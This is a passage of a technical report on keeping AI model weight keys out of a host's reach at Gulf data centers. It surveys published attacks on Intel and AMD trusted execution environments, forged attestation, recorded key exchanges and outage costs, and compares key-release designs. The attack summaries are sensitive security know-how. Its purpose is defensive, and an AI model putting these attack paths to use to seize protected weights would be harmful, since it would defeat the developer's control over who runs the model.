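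Several recent proposals try to keep keys away from machines in unsafe places by proving who owns each machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organization sign a certificate for each of its processors, and that a verifier check the certificate alongside the normal attestation. This adds about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It would stop a thief from passing off a server in his garage as one of G42's. But Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and a host can do that after a seizure. The organization can revoke the certificates, but an isolated broker won't receive the revocation. Sakurai writes that waiting for a robust hardware fix "is not realistic as of 2026".

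### Secrets built into the chip

Memory attacks expose what is in memory at the time. An attack on the chip's built-in secrets can expose more, because those secrets produce the sealing keys and the chip can't replace them.

In 2018, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, a software-only attack that extracted sealing and attestation keys from Intel's SGX by exploiting a flaw in how the processors execute instructions ahead of time. Intel issued microcode updates and removed the flaw from later processors. Because an SGX sealing key depends on the firmware version, updated machines could also switch to new keys. However, a file sealed before the update was still at risk if an attacker already had its key.

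In faulTPM (2023), Hans Niklas Jacob and colleagues attacked the TPM that AMD builds into the firmware of its consumer processors. With a few hours of physical access, they disturbed the processor's voltage at startup and recovered the secrets that protect the TPM's contents, including its sealed data. The weakness is in startup code that AMD can't rewrite on chips it has already sold. In 2021, the same research group used similar voltage faults to extract the secrets behind AMD's attestation keys on three generations of processors.

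Attackers no longer need to open the server to get one of these secrets. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed for attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from this seed and the firmware version, so that an attacker who breaks old firmware can't imitate new firmware. But anyone with the seed can calculate the key for every version and forge attestations that report fully updated firmware.

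AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an older flaw called MilanLaunchy. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says that firmware has blocked that flaw since 2021. That fix offers little protection at a seized site, because the host controls the firmware and, as Shen and Qin point out, the chip's permanent startup code doesn't prevent someone from reinstalling an older version.

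An attacker with this seed can probably calculate sealing keys too, because AMD's firmware interface lets a CVM derive its sealing key from the same chip key that signs attestations. The attacker may be able to do this on another computer and open the file without booting the approved software. The published attack forges attestations, and nobody appears to have demonstrated calculating a sealing key this way. A developer using sealed keys on Milan processors should still assume that an attacker can do it.

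AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes one that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor of EPYC 7003 to 9005 chips. AMD considered the attack out of scope but had already released mitigations, mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. On the EPYC 7003 series, the update did not raise the bootloader's security version, and AMD lists a separate status bit that identifies mitigated machines. A broker that checks only version numbers could therefore accept a vulnerable machine. If the other version numbers also stayed the same, the host could reinstall the vulnerable firmware and still derive the same sealing key.

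### Attacks that need only software

A host has full control of a server's software, so it can also use attacks that need no equipment. Researchers published several against SEV-SNP in 2026.

*Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) changes how data travels inside an AMD processor during startup, so that the security processor treats the protections as set up when they aren't. The attacker can then read and write anywhere in a CVM's memory and forge its attestation. *Mior* (2026) reaches the same result by sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. Both attacks interfere with startup, so they don't help against a loaded instance that started on a machine that hadn't been tampered with.

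*SKYFALL* recovers data from inside CVMs through traces left in the processor's cache. It needs control of the hypervisor, the host program that runs the virtual machines, but not of the startup firmware. StackWarp, which a German team disclosed in January, lets a malicious host run its own code inside a CVM on Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors. That could be worse for a loaded instance than having its main memory read, because code running in the CVM might be able to copy the weights back from the GPU.

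AMD's patches for flaws like these protect only the machines that install them. AMD dated its fixes for Mior and Skyfall August 12, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Mior only in December, weeks after the researchers published. Suppose a host had seized an AMD site in mid-June and installed no updates. At the Llama 3 failure rate, about 56 percent of the one-server instances would still have been running in mid-November, when Skyfall became public, and the host could have tried Skyfall on any of them. With sealed keys, it could have tried Skyfall on every machine in the building and kept trying until the chips wore out. The Skyfall demonstration recovers data from CVMs in general, and finding one particular key might take more work.

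| Attack | Platform | Access | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Intel SGX | Software | Sealing and attestation keys |
| faulTPM | AMD consumer processors | A few hours with the machine | TPM secrets and sealed data |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Interposer | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Interposer | Protected memory |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Interposer | Intel attestation key; other keys from SGX and SEV-SNP memory |
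| DDRop | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Interposer | Protected memory; on TDX, also debug mode and forged attestation |
| Shen and Qin's attack | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Software | Attestation seed, probably also sealing keys |
| Fabricked and Mior | SEV-SNP | Software, including startup firmware | Protected memory and forged attestation |
| Skyfall | SEV-SNP | Software | Data from protected memory |

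### From a forged attestation to the weight key

Losing an attestation key can be as serious as losing a sealing key, even though an attestation key doesn't decrypt anything. An attacker can use it to forge an attestation, and an on-site broker that no one can update may accept the forgery and send *K* to an unprotected machine.

Restricting the broker to a fixed list of machines doesn't prevent this. The host can extract the attestation key from a machine on the list and forge an attestation that carries an approved identifier. Normally, the developer could respond to news of an attack by rejecting the affected processors or requiring newer firmware, but the on-site broker keeps applying the policy it had when the site was cut off.

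Some sealed designs have the same weakness. dstack's local key provider accepts a signed TDX attestation from its own machine. TEE.fail extracts a machine's certification key, and a host with that key could presumably forge an attestation with the approved measurements and receive the sealing key. Cocoon's version uses a check based on a secret inside the processor, so a stolen certification key isn't enough to pass the check. However, its enclave still handles secrets in the kind of memory that the interposers attack.

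Each time the host boots a machine with a sealed file, the approved software puts *K* into protected memory. An attack on that memory can reach *K* there, so the host may not need to extract a sealing key.

### What researchers have shown on GPUs

None of these attacks reads weights from a GPU's memory. The interposers target memory modules that plug into the motherboard. A data-center GPU's memory is much harder to tap because it sits inside the same package as the chip.

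Sources disagree about whether that memory is encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA's two most recent generations of data-center GPUs at the time, store the weights unencrypted and rely on access control to block unauthorized software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about Hopper's H100 but says that the Blackwell B100 encrypts its memory. A developer should get a written answer from NVIDIA for the exact GPU model it plans to use, because without encryption a host that finds a physical way into the memory gets the weights directly.

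Connections between GPUs are another possible target. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that traffic between the eight GPUs of a Hopper server is unencrypted in confidential mode, while Blackwell encrypts it. The paper lists interposers on the main memory and on the link to the processor among the "basic" physical attacks that the GPU's confidential mode should resist. It leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope.

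TEE.fail bypassed the GPU's protections without breaking into the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, then ran the workload on unprotected hardware. An attacker who can do this with the developer's inference software doesn't need to open a GPU, because the broker delivers the key to a machine whose memory the attacker can read.

### Recordings of the key release

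The host can also attack overseas release without a time limit. The weight key *K* crosses the host's network in encrypted messages at every boot, and the host can record them. If someone later breaks the key exchange that protected those messages, the host can recover *K* from an old recording and decrypt the weights still on its disks, even if the developer stopped answering key requests years earlier.

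The host would have to get through two layers, the HTTPS connection and, inside it, the broker's encryption to the CVM's one-time public key. Stealing the broker's certificate key later wouldn't help with a modern HTTPS connection, which uses new temporary keys each time. But both layers commonly rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer would break either. A sealed file relies on symmetric encryption, and no known quantum attack makes guessing a random 256-bit key practical.

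That gives sealing a smaller advantage than it seems to, because a machine with a sealed key received *K* over the same network at its first boot, and an attacker needs only one recording. An on-site broker sends *K* over the building's own network, which the host can also record. In dstack's local key provider, the enclave uses public-key encryption to send the sealing key to the CVM at every boot, and the host carries the message. Sealing avoids the problem only if the chip derives the key without such an exchange and the developer completes the first release where the host can't record it, for example before shipping the server.

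The weights also travel encrypted inside every server. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the processor and GPU agree on a session key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, another public-key method, and pass data through buffers in ordinary memory that the host can read. Under any of the three designs, a host that recorded the exchange and the data passed while a model loaded would have an encrypted copy of the weights. For a trillion-weight model, that copy would take up about a terabyte, which a data center can easily store.

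NIST, the US standards agency, has published post-quantum cryptography standards meant to resist quantum computers. They rely on different mathematical problems from RSA and elliptic curves, so breaking the older methods wouldn't by itself let an attacker decrypt a key release protected by the new ones.

A developer can already protect new key releases with a post-quantum exchange, but it shouldn't assume that its broker uses one. The Confidential Containers protocol, which Trustee follows, specifies RSA and elliptic-curve keys for the inner layer. The outer HTTPS connection can combine an elliptic-curve exchange with a post-quantum one if the software at both ends supports it. Otherwise, the connection may use the elliptic-curve exchange alone without warning, so a reviewer should check which exchange it uses during a test boot. Intel (2026) advertises post-quantum protection for memory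 encryption and microcode in its *2026 Platform Security Report*, but neither covers the connection to a key broker.

Upgrading the connection protects only later key releases. If the developer keeps the same *K*, an old recording can still be used to decrypt the weights. The developer should therefore re-encrypt the weights under a new key when it upgrades, although this can't protect old encrypted files that the host has copied.

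## What outages cost under each design

Operators have good reasons to want the keys on site, most of them unrelated to seizing the building. If the international link fails, a machine that restarts can resume serving within minutes using a local key. With overseas release, it has to wait until the link is restored, and nobody at the site can repair the link.

This matters mainly because Gulf sites have local customers as well as foreign ones. A broken international link would cut foreign customers off from the model anyway, but local customers can reach the building over domestic networks, which keep working when an undersea cable breaks. Reuters cites Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, as saying that the finished Stargate UAE could give the country's entire government and all its businesses access to the most advanced models. A ministry or hospital that relies on the model may need it most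 during a war, when links and power are also most likely to fail.

Overseas release also exposes the operator to faults it did not cause. One broker may serve sites in a dozen countries, so a mistake by the developer's engineers can stop machines from booting in all of them at once.

### Distance adds about a second

A slow connection to the broker adds little to boot time. By Cocoon's figures, a signed attestation takes about 50 milliseconds, and most of the remaining delay is travel time. If a round trip between the Gulf and an American data center takes 200 milliseconds, the key arrives in a little over a second, because opening the HTTPS connection and completing the exchange takes about five round trips. The machine then has to load the model, and reading a terabyte of weights takes 100 seconds even at 10 gigabytes a second. Moving the broker into the building would therefore make the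 boot about 1 percent faster.

Key release also needs very little bandwidth. If each exchange takes 20 kilobytes, all 2,048 servers in the Llama 3 example could get their keys with about 40 megabytes of traffic, which a 10-megabit-per-second satellite connection could carry in about half a minute. A congested or indirect link is therefore almost as good as a healthy one, and only a complete loss of connection prevents servers from booting.

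### Cable damage

On September 6, 2025, several undersea cables failed in the Red Sea. *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (Gambrell, 2025) names two damaged systems near Jeddah, SMW4 and IMEWE, and a third, FALCON, that Kuwait reported cut. Customers of both state-owned networks in the UAE complained of slow internet. *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that Microsoft rerouted Azure cloud traffic without interruption but still expected delays the next evening. *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut* (Barton, 2025) reports that Microsoft had stopped detecting problems with Azure itself on the day of the cuts. A machine booting in the UAE that weekend could probably still have reached a broker overseas.

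Repairs can take weeks because a ship has to find the damage and stay above it, but the delay matters less where other cables can carry the traffic. Pakistan had less spare capacity in an earlier case. Faults in SMW4 and another cable, AAE-1, disrupted its internet for four months and left it 1,750 gigabits per second short, according to The News' *Internet services restored*. The country stayed connected, however, so an operator could have given priority to a few megabytes of key traffic.

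A future war could cause worse outages in the Gulf. Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026) reports that Iranian officials told Reuters in October that Iran could strike undersea cables there if the United States and Israel attacked again. Iran could also block repairs, and outages could last months. The UAE has a coast outside the Strait of Hormuz and land borders with Saudi Arabia and Oman, so damage inside the Gulf alone would not isolate it completely.

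### Failures at the key service

The broker can also fail while every cable is intact. On October 20, 2025, a fault in the Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted the launch of new virtual machines for about 14 hours. Virtual machines that were already running stayed available, according to BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape*. If an overseas broker failed, loaded instances would similarly keep running, but anything that had to boot would wait.

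In May 2026, one zone in the same Virginia region lost power after its equipment overheated. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that some services were still impaired the next morning. If the developer's only broker had been in that zone, machines in the Gulf might have waited overnight for their keys.

Expired certificates cause outages too. On December 6, 2018, one in Ericsson's network software left tens of millions of mobile users in Britain without data for most of a day. A key broker has the same weakness, because a CVM that rejects the broker's certificate won't send its evidence. Certificates can also expire during a long network outage. Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* warns customers that a cluster may need new management certificates after it reconnects, and tells them to contact support.

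### War damage

Iranian strikes on March 1, 2026 took two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. A *zone* is one or more data centers meant to fail independently of the region's other zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once broke the standard recovery plans, which rely on zones backing each other up.

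Two days later, AWS said it expected a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). In September, it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline (*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). InfoQ reported that the damage there exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand (*AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026).

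A key service has to be outside the host's control and out of range of the weapons that threaten the site. Putting the broker for a UAE site in nearby Bahrain would meet only the first requirement, since the same attacks reached both countries in March.

Local keys would not have helped restore service in a destroyed building, since they would probably have been lost with the hardware. Haranas quotes AWS as saying that most customers resumed operations in other regions, from backups or from data they could still copy. A developer with the original weights and keys at home can do the same under any of the designs.

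### The cost of losing the link

Suppose a site has *N* servers, each with one loaded instance, and each has *r* unplanned restarts a day that require the weight key. The link is down for *L* days. A server that restarts on day *s* of the outage is idle for the remaining *L* − *s* days, so the expected loss in server-days is about

$$\int_0^L N r\,(L-s)\,ds = \frac{N r L^2}{2}$$

The site would normally deliver *NL* server-days in that time, so the fraction it loses is about *rL*/2. (The formula slightly overstates long outages, because a server that is already waiting can't fail again.)

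On the Llama 3 figures, *N* is 2,048 and *r* is 1/264. The site would lose about 4 server-days, or 0.2 percent of capacity, in a one-day outage, and about 190 server-days, or 1.3 percent, in a week-long outage. It would lose about 5.5 percent in a 30-day outage and about 20 percent in a four-month outage, with more than a third of the servers idle by the end of the four months.

Because the loss grows with the square of *L*, seven separate one-day outages cause a total loss of about 27 server-days, while one seven-day outage causes a loss of 190. An operator worried about annual losses should therefore focus more on rare long outages than on frequent short ones.

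Models that need several servers lose more. If each instance spans four servers and any failure stops all four, the loss from a week offline is about 5 percent. The formula also omits boots that the operator wants to make but has to postpone, such as those for starting extra copies to meet a surge in demand or installing a new model.

An on-site broker that stays up avoids all these losses. Sealed keys avoid nearly all of them, but a new server or one with a replacement processor still has to wait for its first release. For an outage of a day or a week, though, either design saves the operator only about 1 percent of capacity, which is a small benefit for letting a future host boot the servers.

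### Cheap outages mean a slow cut

Outages cause little disruption because servers seldom restart, and for the same reason deliberately cutting off the keys takes months to have much effect. Erasing the weight key after loading would make a cutoff work faster, but at the crash rate NVIDIA observed, it would also make ordinary outages much more disruptive.

| Average time between restarts that need the key | Capacity lost in a one-day outage | Capacity lost in a one-week outage | Half the instances gone after a cut in |
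|---|---|---|---|
| 264 days (the Llama 3 rate) | 0.2% | 1.3% | 183 days |
| 30 days | 1.6% | 11% | 21 days |
| 3.3 days (every engine crash) | 14% | 59% | 2.3 days |

The middle row is an illustration, but a developer could get a similar result by requiring a fresh key at a monthly restart. The machines behave the same way after an accidental cable break as after a seizure, so a rule that ends the host's use sooner also means more lost service for the operator in every outage. Google's connected Gemini appliance, which shuts down after 30 minutes without contact, is stricter than any row in the table.

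A developer choosing the design in the bottom row would need a very dependable link. Even a 12-hour outage would reduce average capacity during the outage by about 7 percent, and about one instance in seven would be down by the end.

### When the power fails too

All these figures are for a site that still has power. If the power and the link fail together, every loaded instance is lost, and with overseas release none can restart until the link is restored. Suppose the power is off for six hours and the link for a week. Each of the 2,048 servers sits idle for 6.75 days after the power returns, a total of about 13,800 server-days. That is more than 70 times the server-days lost in the same link outage with steady power, and local users lose the whole service.

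If a site loses all power once every five years, and the power and the link fail independently, a week-long link outage has only a 0.4 percent chance of including a power failure. But a war or an earthquake can cause both. Suppose one such event every 20 years leaves the site with power but no link for a month. The average loss is then about 3,000 server-days a year, or 0.4 percent of annual capacity. An operator could fairly object that this average is little comfort to a government that loses the service for the entire month of an emergency.

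This is the best case for local keys, but not every kind of local key helps.

| Event | Overseas release | On-site broker | Sealed keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link or key service fails | Restarted machines wait | Machines restart while a broker is running | Machines restart; first boots wait |
| Site loses power, link works | Machines fetch the key again | Machines restart, but a memory-only root secret needs re-entry first | Machines restart |
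| Both fail | Whole site waits for the link | Same wait if the root secret was only in memory; otherwise machines restart | Machines restart |

A site with an on-site broker can survive the combined failure only if its root secret comes back automatically after a blackout. A host that seized the building would also benefit from that automatic recovery.

For local keys to help, the combined failure also has to leave the servers intact. The March strikes disrupted power and caused structural damage, and AWS said that fighting the fires had caused water damage. Local keys help most when an attack hits a substation and the cables but misses the building.

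### What AWS and Google do at a disconnected reboot

AWS and Google already sell machines that run in a customer's building but depend on a cloud region elsewhere. Both companies have had to decide what happens when one reboots without a connection.

AWS Outposts are racks of Amazon hardware that AWS manages from a parent region. AWS says they are not designed for disconnected operation. If the connection to the region fails, running virtual machines and their attached disks keep working, but customers can't launch, start or stop virtual machines. AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance* says that after a complete power outage, some resources may not return to service automatically.

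AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes how the key for an encrypted network disk moves:

1. AWS stores the disk's data key in encrypted form, alongside the disk's other settings.
2. When a customer attaches the disk, AWS sends the encrypted data key to its Key Management Service (KMS), which alone holds the key that can decrypt it.
3. KMS decrypts the data key, then encrypts it again to a public key belonging to the particular server.
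4. The server's Nitro card, a separate controller that handles storage, decrypts the data key and keeps it only in volatile memory while the disk is attached.

This closely resembles overseas release, with the disk's data key corresponding to the weight key. The key service must respond each time the disk is attached, but isn't needed between attachments.

AWS's *Announcing static stability for Amazon EC2 instances backed by EC2 instance store* (2024) says that virtual machines on Outposts that use a server's local disks now restart automatically after a power failure or reboot, even without a connection, while those using network disks do not. The announcement doesn't attribute the difference to KMS, and attaching a network disk needs other services in the region besides KMS. AWS's *Data protection* says that decrypting an Outposts rack's data requires the Nitro Security Key, a removable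 device kept on site. Offline recovery presumably depends on this device, which would mean the means of decryption stays in the building. AWS (2026) extended the feature to local Kubernetes clusters in June 2026, so there seems to be demand for it.

When Google Distributed Cloud connected hardware loses contact with Google, it enters what Google calls survivability mode, and workloads continue for up to 7 days. By default, a machine that reboots during that time can't rejoin its cluster. Google Cloud's *Security best practices* explains that if customers choose to manage their own disk keys in Google's Cloud KMS, each machine fetches a key at every cold start to unlock its disks. The customer must create the key in the same Google Cloud region as the installation, so the loss of that region could leave every restarted machine waiting for its key.

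Customers can allow offline reboots for a limited time instead. Google Cloud's *Create and manage clusters* lists a default of zero and a minimum of 30 minutes, and Google Cloud sets the maximum at 7 days. The instructions warn that machines can reboot and rejoin during this window "even if you disable or delete the storage key", and that a longer window increases the risk. At the maximum, the setting can protect the operator when both power and the link fail, provided the link returns within a week, but it would also give the host a week of reboots after a seizure.

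A local key may not be enough to boot during a disconnection. In its guide to preparing local clusters for a disconnection, AWS warns that the regional store for software images is unreachable, that workloads can't get new cloud credentials and that the cluster's own address may stop resolving. An operator who accepts the security risk of a local key but leaves one of these dependencies abroad may still be unable to run the data center.

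### Making overseas release more reliable

The developer can run brokers in several regions, preferably on different continents and with different cloud providers. If two regions were each down for 14 hours a year and failed independently, both would be down at once for about 80 seconds a year. The real overlap would be longer, because the brokers would probably share software and engineers, and perhaps a certificate with one expiry date. BTW Media suggests asking whether the standby already has capacity and working credentials, and whether switching to it requires anything from the failed region. For a key service, the CVM itself should make the switch, by trying a second approved address when the first doesn't respond.

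More brokers also mean more places to protect and switch off. If a developer stops two of its three brokers after a seizure and forgets the third, the host can keep booting.

The site needs more than one path to them. Buying capacity on two cables may not be enough, because cables that look separate on paper can share a route or other physical infrastructure, as Ponraj's *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* points out. The Red Sea cuts damaged several systems in one area. A site in the UAE would do better with one path through the Gulf of Oman and another overland, each on fiber that the operator has traced from end to end.

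A satellite terminal could handle the key traffic if every cable failed, but it may fail in the same crisis. Xinhua's *Internet disruptions reported on vessels in Persian Gulf* (2026) reports that several ships lost both Starlink and the older VSAT satellite service for about half a day on June 8. A ship close to the UAE coast stayed online through land networks. The cause is unknown, though some sailors suspected American measures against Iran. The operator should also test whether the site's own defenses disrupt the terminal, since Reuters reports that the redesign of the UAE campus includes electronic jamming equipment.

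These extra paths don't weaken the developer's control, because the broker can refuse a request whether it arrives by satellite or by cable.

Operators can also reduce restarts during an outage by postponing updates and planned maintenance until the link returns, and they can keep spare instances loaded to replace servers that do restart. At the Llama 3 rate, 2,048 servers would have about 54 restarts in a week, so 54 spares, or 2.6 percent more servers, would roughly cover a week offline. If the host seized the site, it would also get those extra loaded servers.

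Backup power deals with the worst case more directly, because loaded instances that never lose power don't need their keys again. Reuters lists backup power and cooling among the likely changes to the UAE campus. For overseas release, the generators need enough fuel for the longest power failure the operator wants to survive, and they must power the GPU servers as well as the lights and network equipment. Those generators would also help a host keep loaded instances running after a seizure, but the host still couldn't boot new ones.

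## Designs in between, and how to choose for a site

Several designs fall between releasing keys from overseas at every boot and storing them on site in a form that survives a power outage. In each, the site can recover from some failures on its own but needs someone abroad for the rest.

### A memory-only broker, on purpose

If an on-site broker keeps its root secret only in memory, as Contrast's does, the developer must verify the broker and re-enter the secret after a restart. This is inconvenient, but a developer worried about seizure may want it.

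The site can then keep restarting machines for weeks without its link, as long as the power stays on. After a blackout, it has to wait for the developer, which takes minutes if the link works.

After a cut, the host can boot machines until the last broker stops. How long that takes depends mainly on whether a running broker may pass the secret to a new one, and less on the number of brokers. If each broker's server fails once every 264 days, the Llama 3 rate, and the surviving broker can pass the secret to a replacement, two brokers would last about 95 years on average. If the software forbids the handover, two brokers would last 264 × (1 + 1/2) = 396 days on average, and three would last 484.

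Forbidding the handover costs very little in normal times, because the developer can re-enter the secret in a failed broker whenever the link is up. The chance that two working brokers both fail during a week-long outage is about 0.07 percent. (A broker needs no GPUs, so its server would probably last longer than these figures suggest, which helps the operator and the host alike.)

The design has two weak points. First, the host can put the brokers on their own batteries, so a blackout that should end the host's access won't shut them down. Second, in the lifecycle that NVIDIA describes, the software provider and the platform operator control the broker's configuration, and the operator might switch on replication or a disk copy. The developer therefore has to take over control of the configuration. It should also write down in advance when its staff must refuse to re-enter the secret.

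### Splitting the key between the site and abroad

A developer can divide the weight key *K* into shares, so that one share alone is useless. The simplest method uses XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The developer picks a random string *A* as long as *K* and computes *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*. With a 4-bit key:

$$K = 1011, \quad A = 0110, \quad B = K \oplus A = 1101$$

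The site keeps *A* and a broker abroad keeps *B*. At boot, the CVM gets *A* locally, requests *B* from the broker and computes *A* ⊕ *B* = 1011 in protected memory. Someone who has only *A* learns nothing about *K*, because each of the 16 possible keys matches some value of *B*.

XOR needs both shares every time. A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 can make any two of three shares sufficient. The developer hides *K* as the starting point of a straight line and gives out points on it. Working modulo 17, with *K* = 11 and a random slope of 5, the line is

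$$f(x) = 11 + 5x \pmod{17}$$

and the shares are *f*(1) = 16, *f*(2) = 4 and *f*(3) = 9. Two points determine a line, so any two shares are enough to calculate *f*(0), which is *K*. With the first two, for example, 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. One point fits a line through every possible *K*.

Whether a seized site can boot with a split key depends on how many of the shares are in the building. If two of the three are there, even in separate rooms under separate administrators, the host has both and can boot without anyone abroad. If only one is there, each boot needs a share from outside, so after the cut the site behaves just as it would under overseas release.

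The timing matters as much as the count.

| When the site needs the foreign share | What the site behaves like after the cut |
|---|---|
| At every machine's boot | Overseas release |
| When an on-site broker starts | A memory-only broker |
| Once, at installation | Sealed keys, or an on-site broker whose secret survives |

Splitting the key and requesting the foreign share at every boot gives the same result as overseas release. The main reason to split the key is to protect it against theft. An intruder who breaks into the overseas broker gets only *B*, which can't decrypt anything by itself. A host that records the key release and breaks its encryption years later also gets only *B*. To complete the key, the host still has to extract *A* from the site's hardware, provided the developer installed *A* before shipping the machine and never sent it over the host's network. Splitting the key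 doesn't protect a loaded instance, because the whole of *K* has been in memory.

### A fixed number of offline boots

Luis Sarmenta, Marten van Dijk and colleagues described *count-limited objects* in 2006. These are encrypted keys or data that a machine can use only while a hardware counter is within a set range, so a developer could issue a key that works five times. The researchers had offline payments and digital rights management in mind, but the same idea would let a machine reboot a few times without the developer's involvement.

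The counter has to be in hardware, because the host could restore an old copy of a count kept on disk. Suppose a TPM's monotonic counter stands at 40 when the developer releases *K*, and the CVM seals *K* with a limit of 45. An offline boot then goes as follows:

1. The CVM asks the TPM to raise the counter.
2. The TPM raises it to 41 and returns an authenticated confirmation.
3. The CVM checks that 41 is no higher than 45, and only then unseals *K*.
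4. After four more boots the counter reaches 45. The next one takes it to 46, and the CVM refuses.

The CVM must wait for the counter to increase before it unseals *K*. Otherwise, the host could cut the power before the counter increased, and do so at every boot, so that none were counted. The CVM also needs proof that the TPM carried out that particular CVM's request. If it checked only that the counter had increased, the host could start several CVMs together, pass one request to the TPM and show the same new value to all of them.

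Sarmenta and colleagues proposed extra features that would let the TPM enforce the limit itself. A current TPM can compare a counter with a fixed value before it unseals something, but unsealing doesn't raise the counter, so the approved software has to do it. A policy can also test the TPM's count of its own resets, but a host can start new CVMs without resetting the machine.

While the link is up, the developer can top up the allowance at each online boot. After the cut nobody can, and each machine stops for good when it has used its last boot and then fails. That may take a surprisingly long time, because servers seldom restart. At the Llama 3 rate, if the host repairs and reboots each failed server promptly:

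| Offline boots allowed per machine | Half of the one-server instances gone after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 183 days |
| 1 | 443 days |
| 3 | 969 days |

The site needs at least one boot per machine to get through a blackout with the link down, but that allowance more than doubles the host's time if no blackout happens. A shared allowance, which an on-site broker could count for the whole building, has the same problem. With 2,048 servers, a pool of 2,048 boots covers one blackout, but a host that never loses power can use it to replace every failed instance for 264 days. The counter records only that a machine booted, so it can't distinguish an emergency restart from a routine one.

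A boot allowance also limits how many times the host can try some attacks on the hardware. The host uses up one boot each time it loads *K* into protected memory to try to read it there. The allowance doesn't limit attempts to attack the startup process, because the host can cut the power before the software reaches the counter. A successful attack of this kind may bypass the counter altogether.

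### Brokers in other countries

A broker can also be in a third country, which protects the site from failures at the developer's end. It otherwise works like any overseas broker. But the cut, as defined here, separates the site from the developer, and the site's link to the third country may still work. If it does, the host can keep booting until somebody tells the broker to stop releasing keys.

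Permission that expires unless the developer renews it suits a broker abroad better than a machine in the data center, because the host controls the data center's clocks.

If a single broker in a third country holds the key, that country's government can force the broker to release it or block the release. Splitting the key among brokers in several countries reduces that risk. For example, if brokers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each hold one share of *K* and the CVM needs two, no government can give the host the key on its own, and the site can still boot when one broker is down.

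With *n* brokers of which *t* must answer, boots stop when *n* − *t* + 1 of them are silent. It makes no difference whether they are silent because of a fault or because the developer told them to refuse, so an arrangement that survives more failures also needs more refusals to end a host's access. If each broker is down for 14 hours a year and they fail independently:

| Brokers that must answer | Refusals needed to stop boots | Expected time per year when the site can't boot |
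|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 | 14 hours |
| Either of two, each with the whole key | 2 | 80 seconds |
| Any two of three, each with a share | 2 | 4 minutes |
| All three, each with a share | 1 | 42 hours |

Requiring two of three brokers is nearly as reliable as keeping two full copies of the key, and a thief who breaks into one broker gets nothing. I see little reason to prefer full copies except simplicity.

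An international body might hold one of the shares. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that governing AI will probably take a multilateral institution with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, alongside attestation built into chips. The paper is about open-weight models, which anyone can download, so there is no weight key to withhold. Holding a share of a weight key would be a narrower job than governing AI. The body would need to be able to refuse within hours, which could be difficult if the host government were a member.

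Some software divides a different kind of control among several signers, which can stop one person from approving new software alone. Phala's *Release Notes* for dstack's cloud version list this kind of governance, with a timelock, and a choice between a local key provider and a separate broker. The signers don't take part in each boot, so their number doesn't affect whether a machine running approved software gets its key.

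### OPAQUE's manifest

OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, introduced a Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Anthropic among its customers and reports that technology from an Abu Dhabi institute gives OPAQUE a foothold in "sovereign" AI projects, in which governments want AI under their own jurisdiction.

In software, a manifest is usually a machine-readable list of what a package contains or may do. A signed manifest for weights could specify which machines may hold a model and who may release its key. The signature proves who wrote these rules, but after a seizure it matters more who can still apply and change them. A developer evaluating any such product should find out where its root secret is stored, whether a reboot requires a response from outside the site, and whether a broker will accept an old manifest in place of the current one.

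### The Gemini appliance that vanishes at power-off

Cirrascale, an American cloud company, sells Google's Gemini on a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs that customers can keep in their own buildings. Google, a frontier AI developer, doesn't own the server. Cirrascale offers a connected version and a fully air-gapped one, which has no outside network link that could be cut.

In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says the model exists only in volatile memory: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If someone violates the confidential-computing protections, he says, the machine switches off, records a marker and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) also reports that the model isn't stored on a hard drive.

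Any loaded instance loses the readable weights at power-off, so this doesn't set the appliance apart. The designs differ in what the machine needs to start again, and Driggers doesn't say what the appliance needs. He does explain how a customer gets a new version of the model. A machine that is allowed to connect does so briefly, over a private line to Google. For a customer that never connects, Cirrascale takes away the old server and delivers one with the new version.

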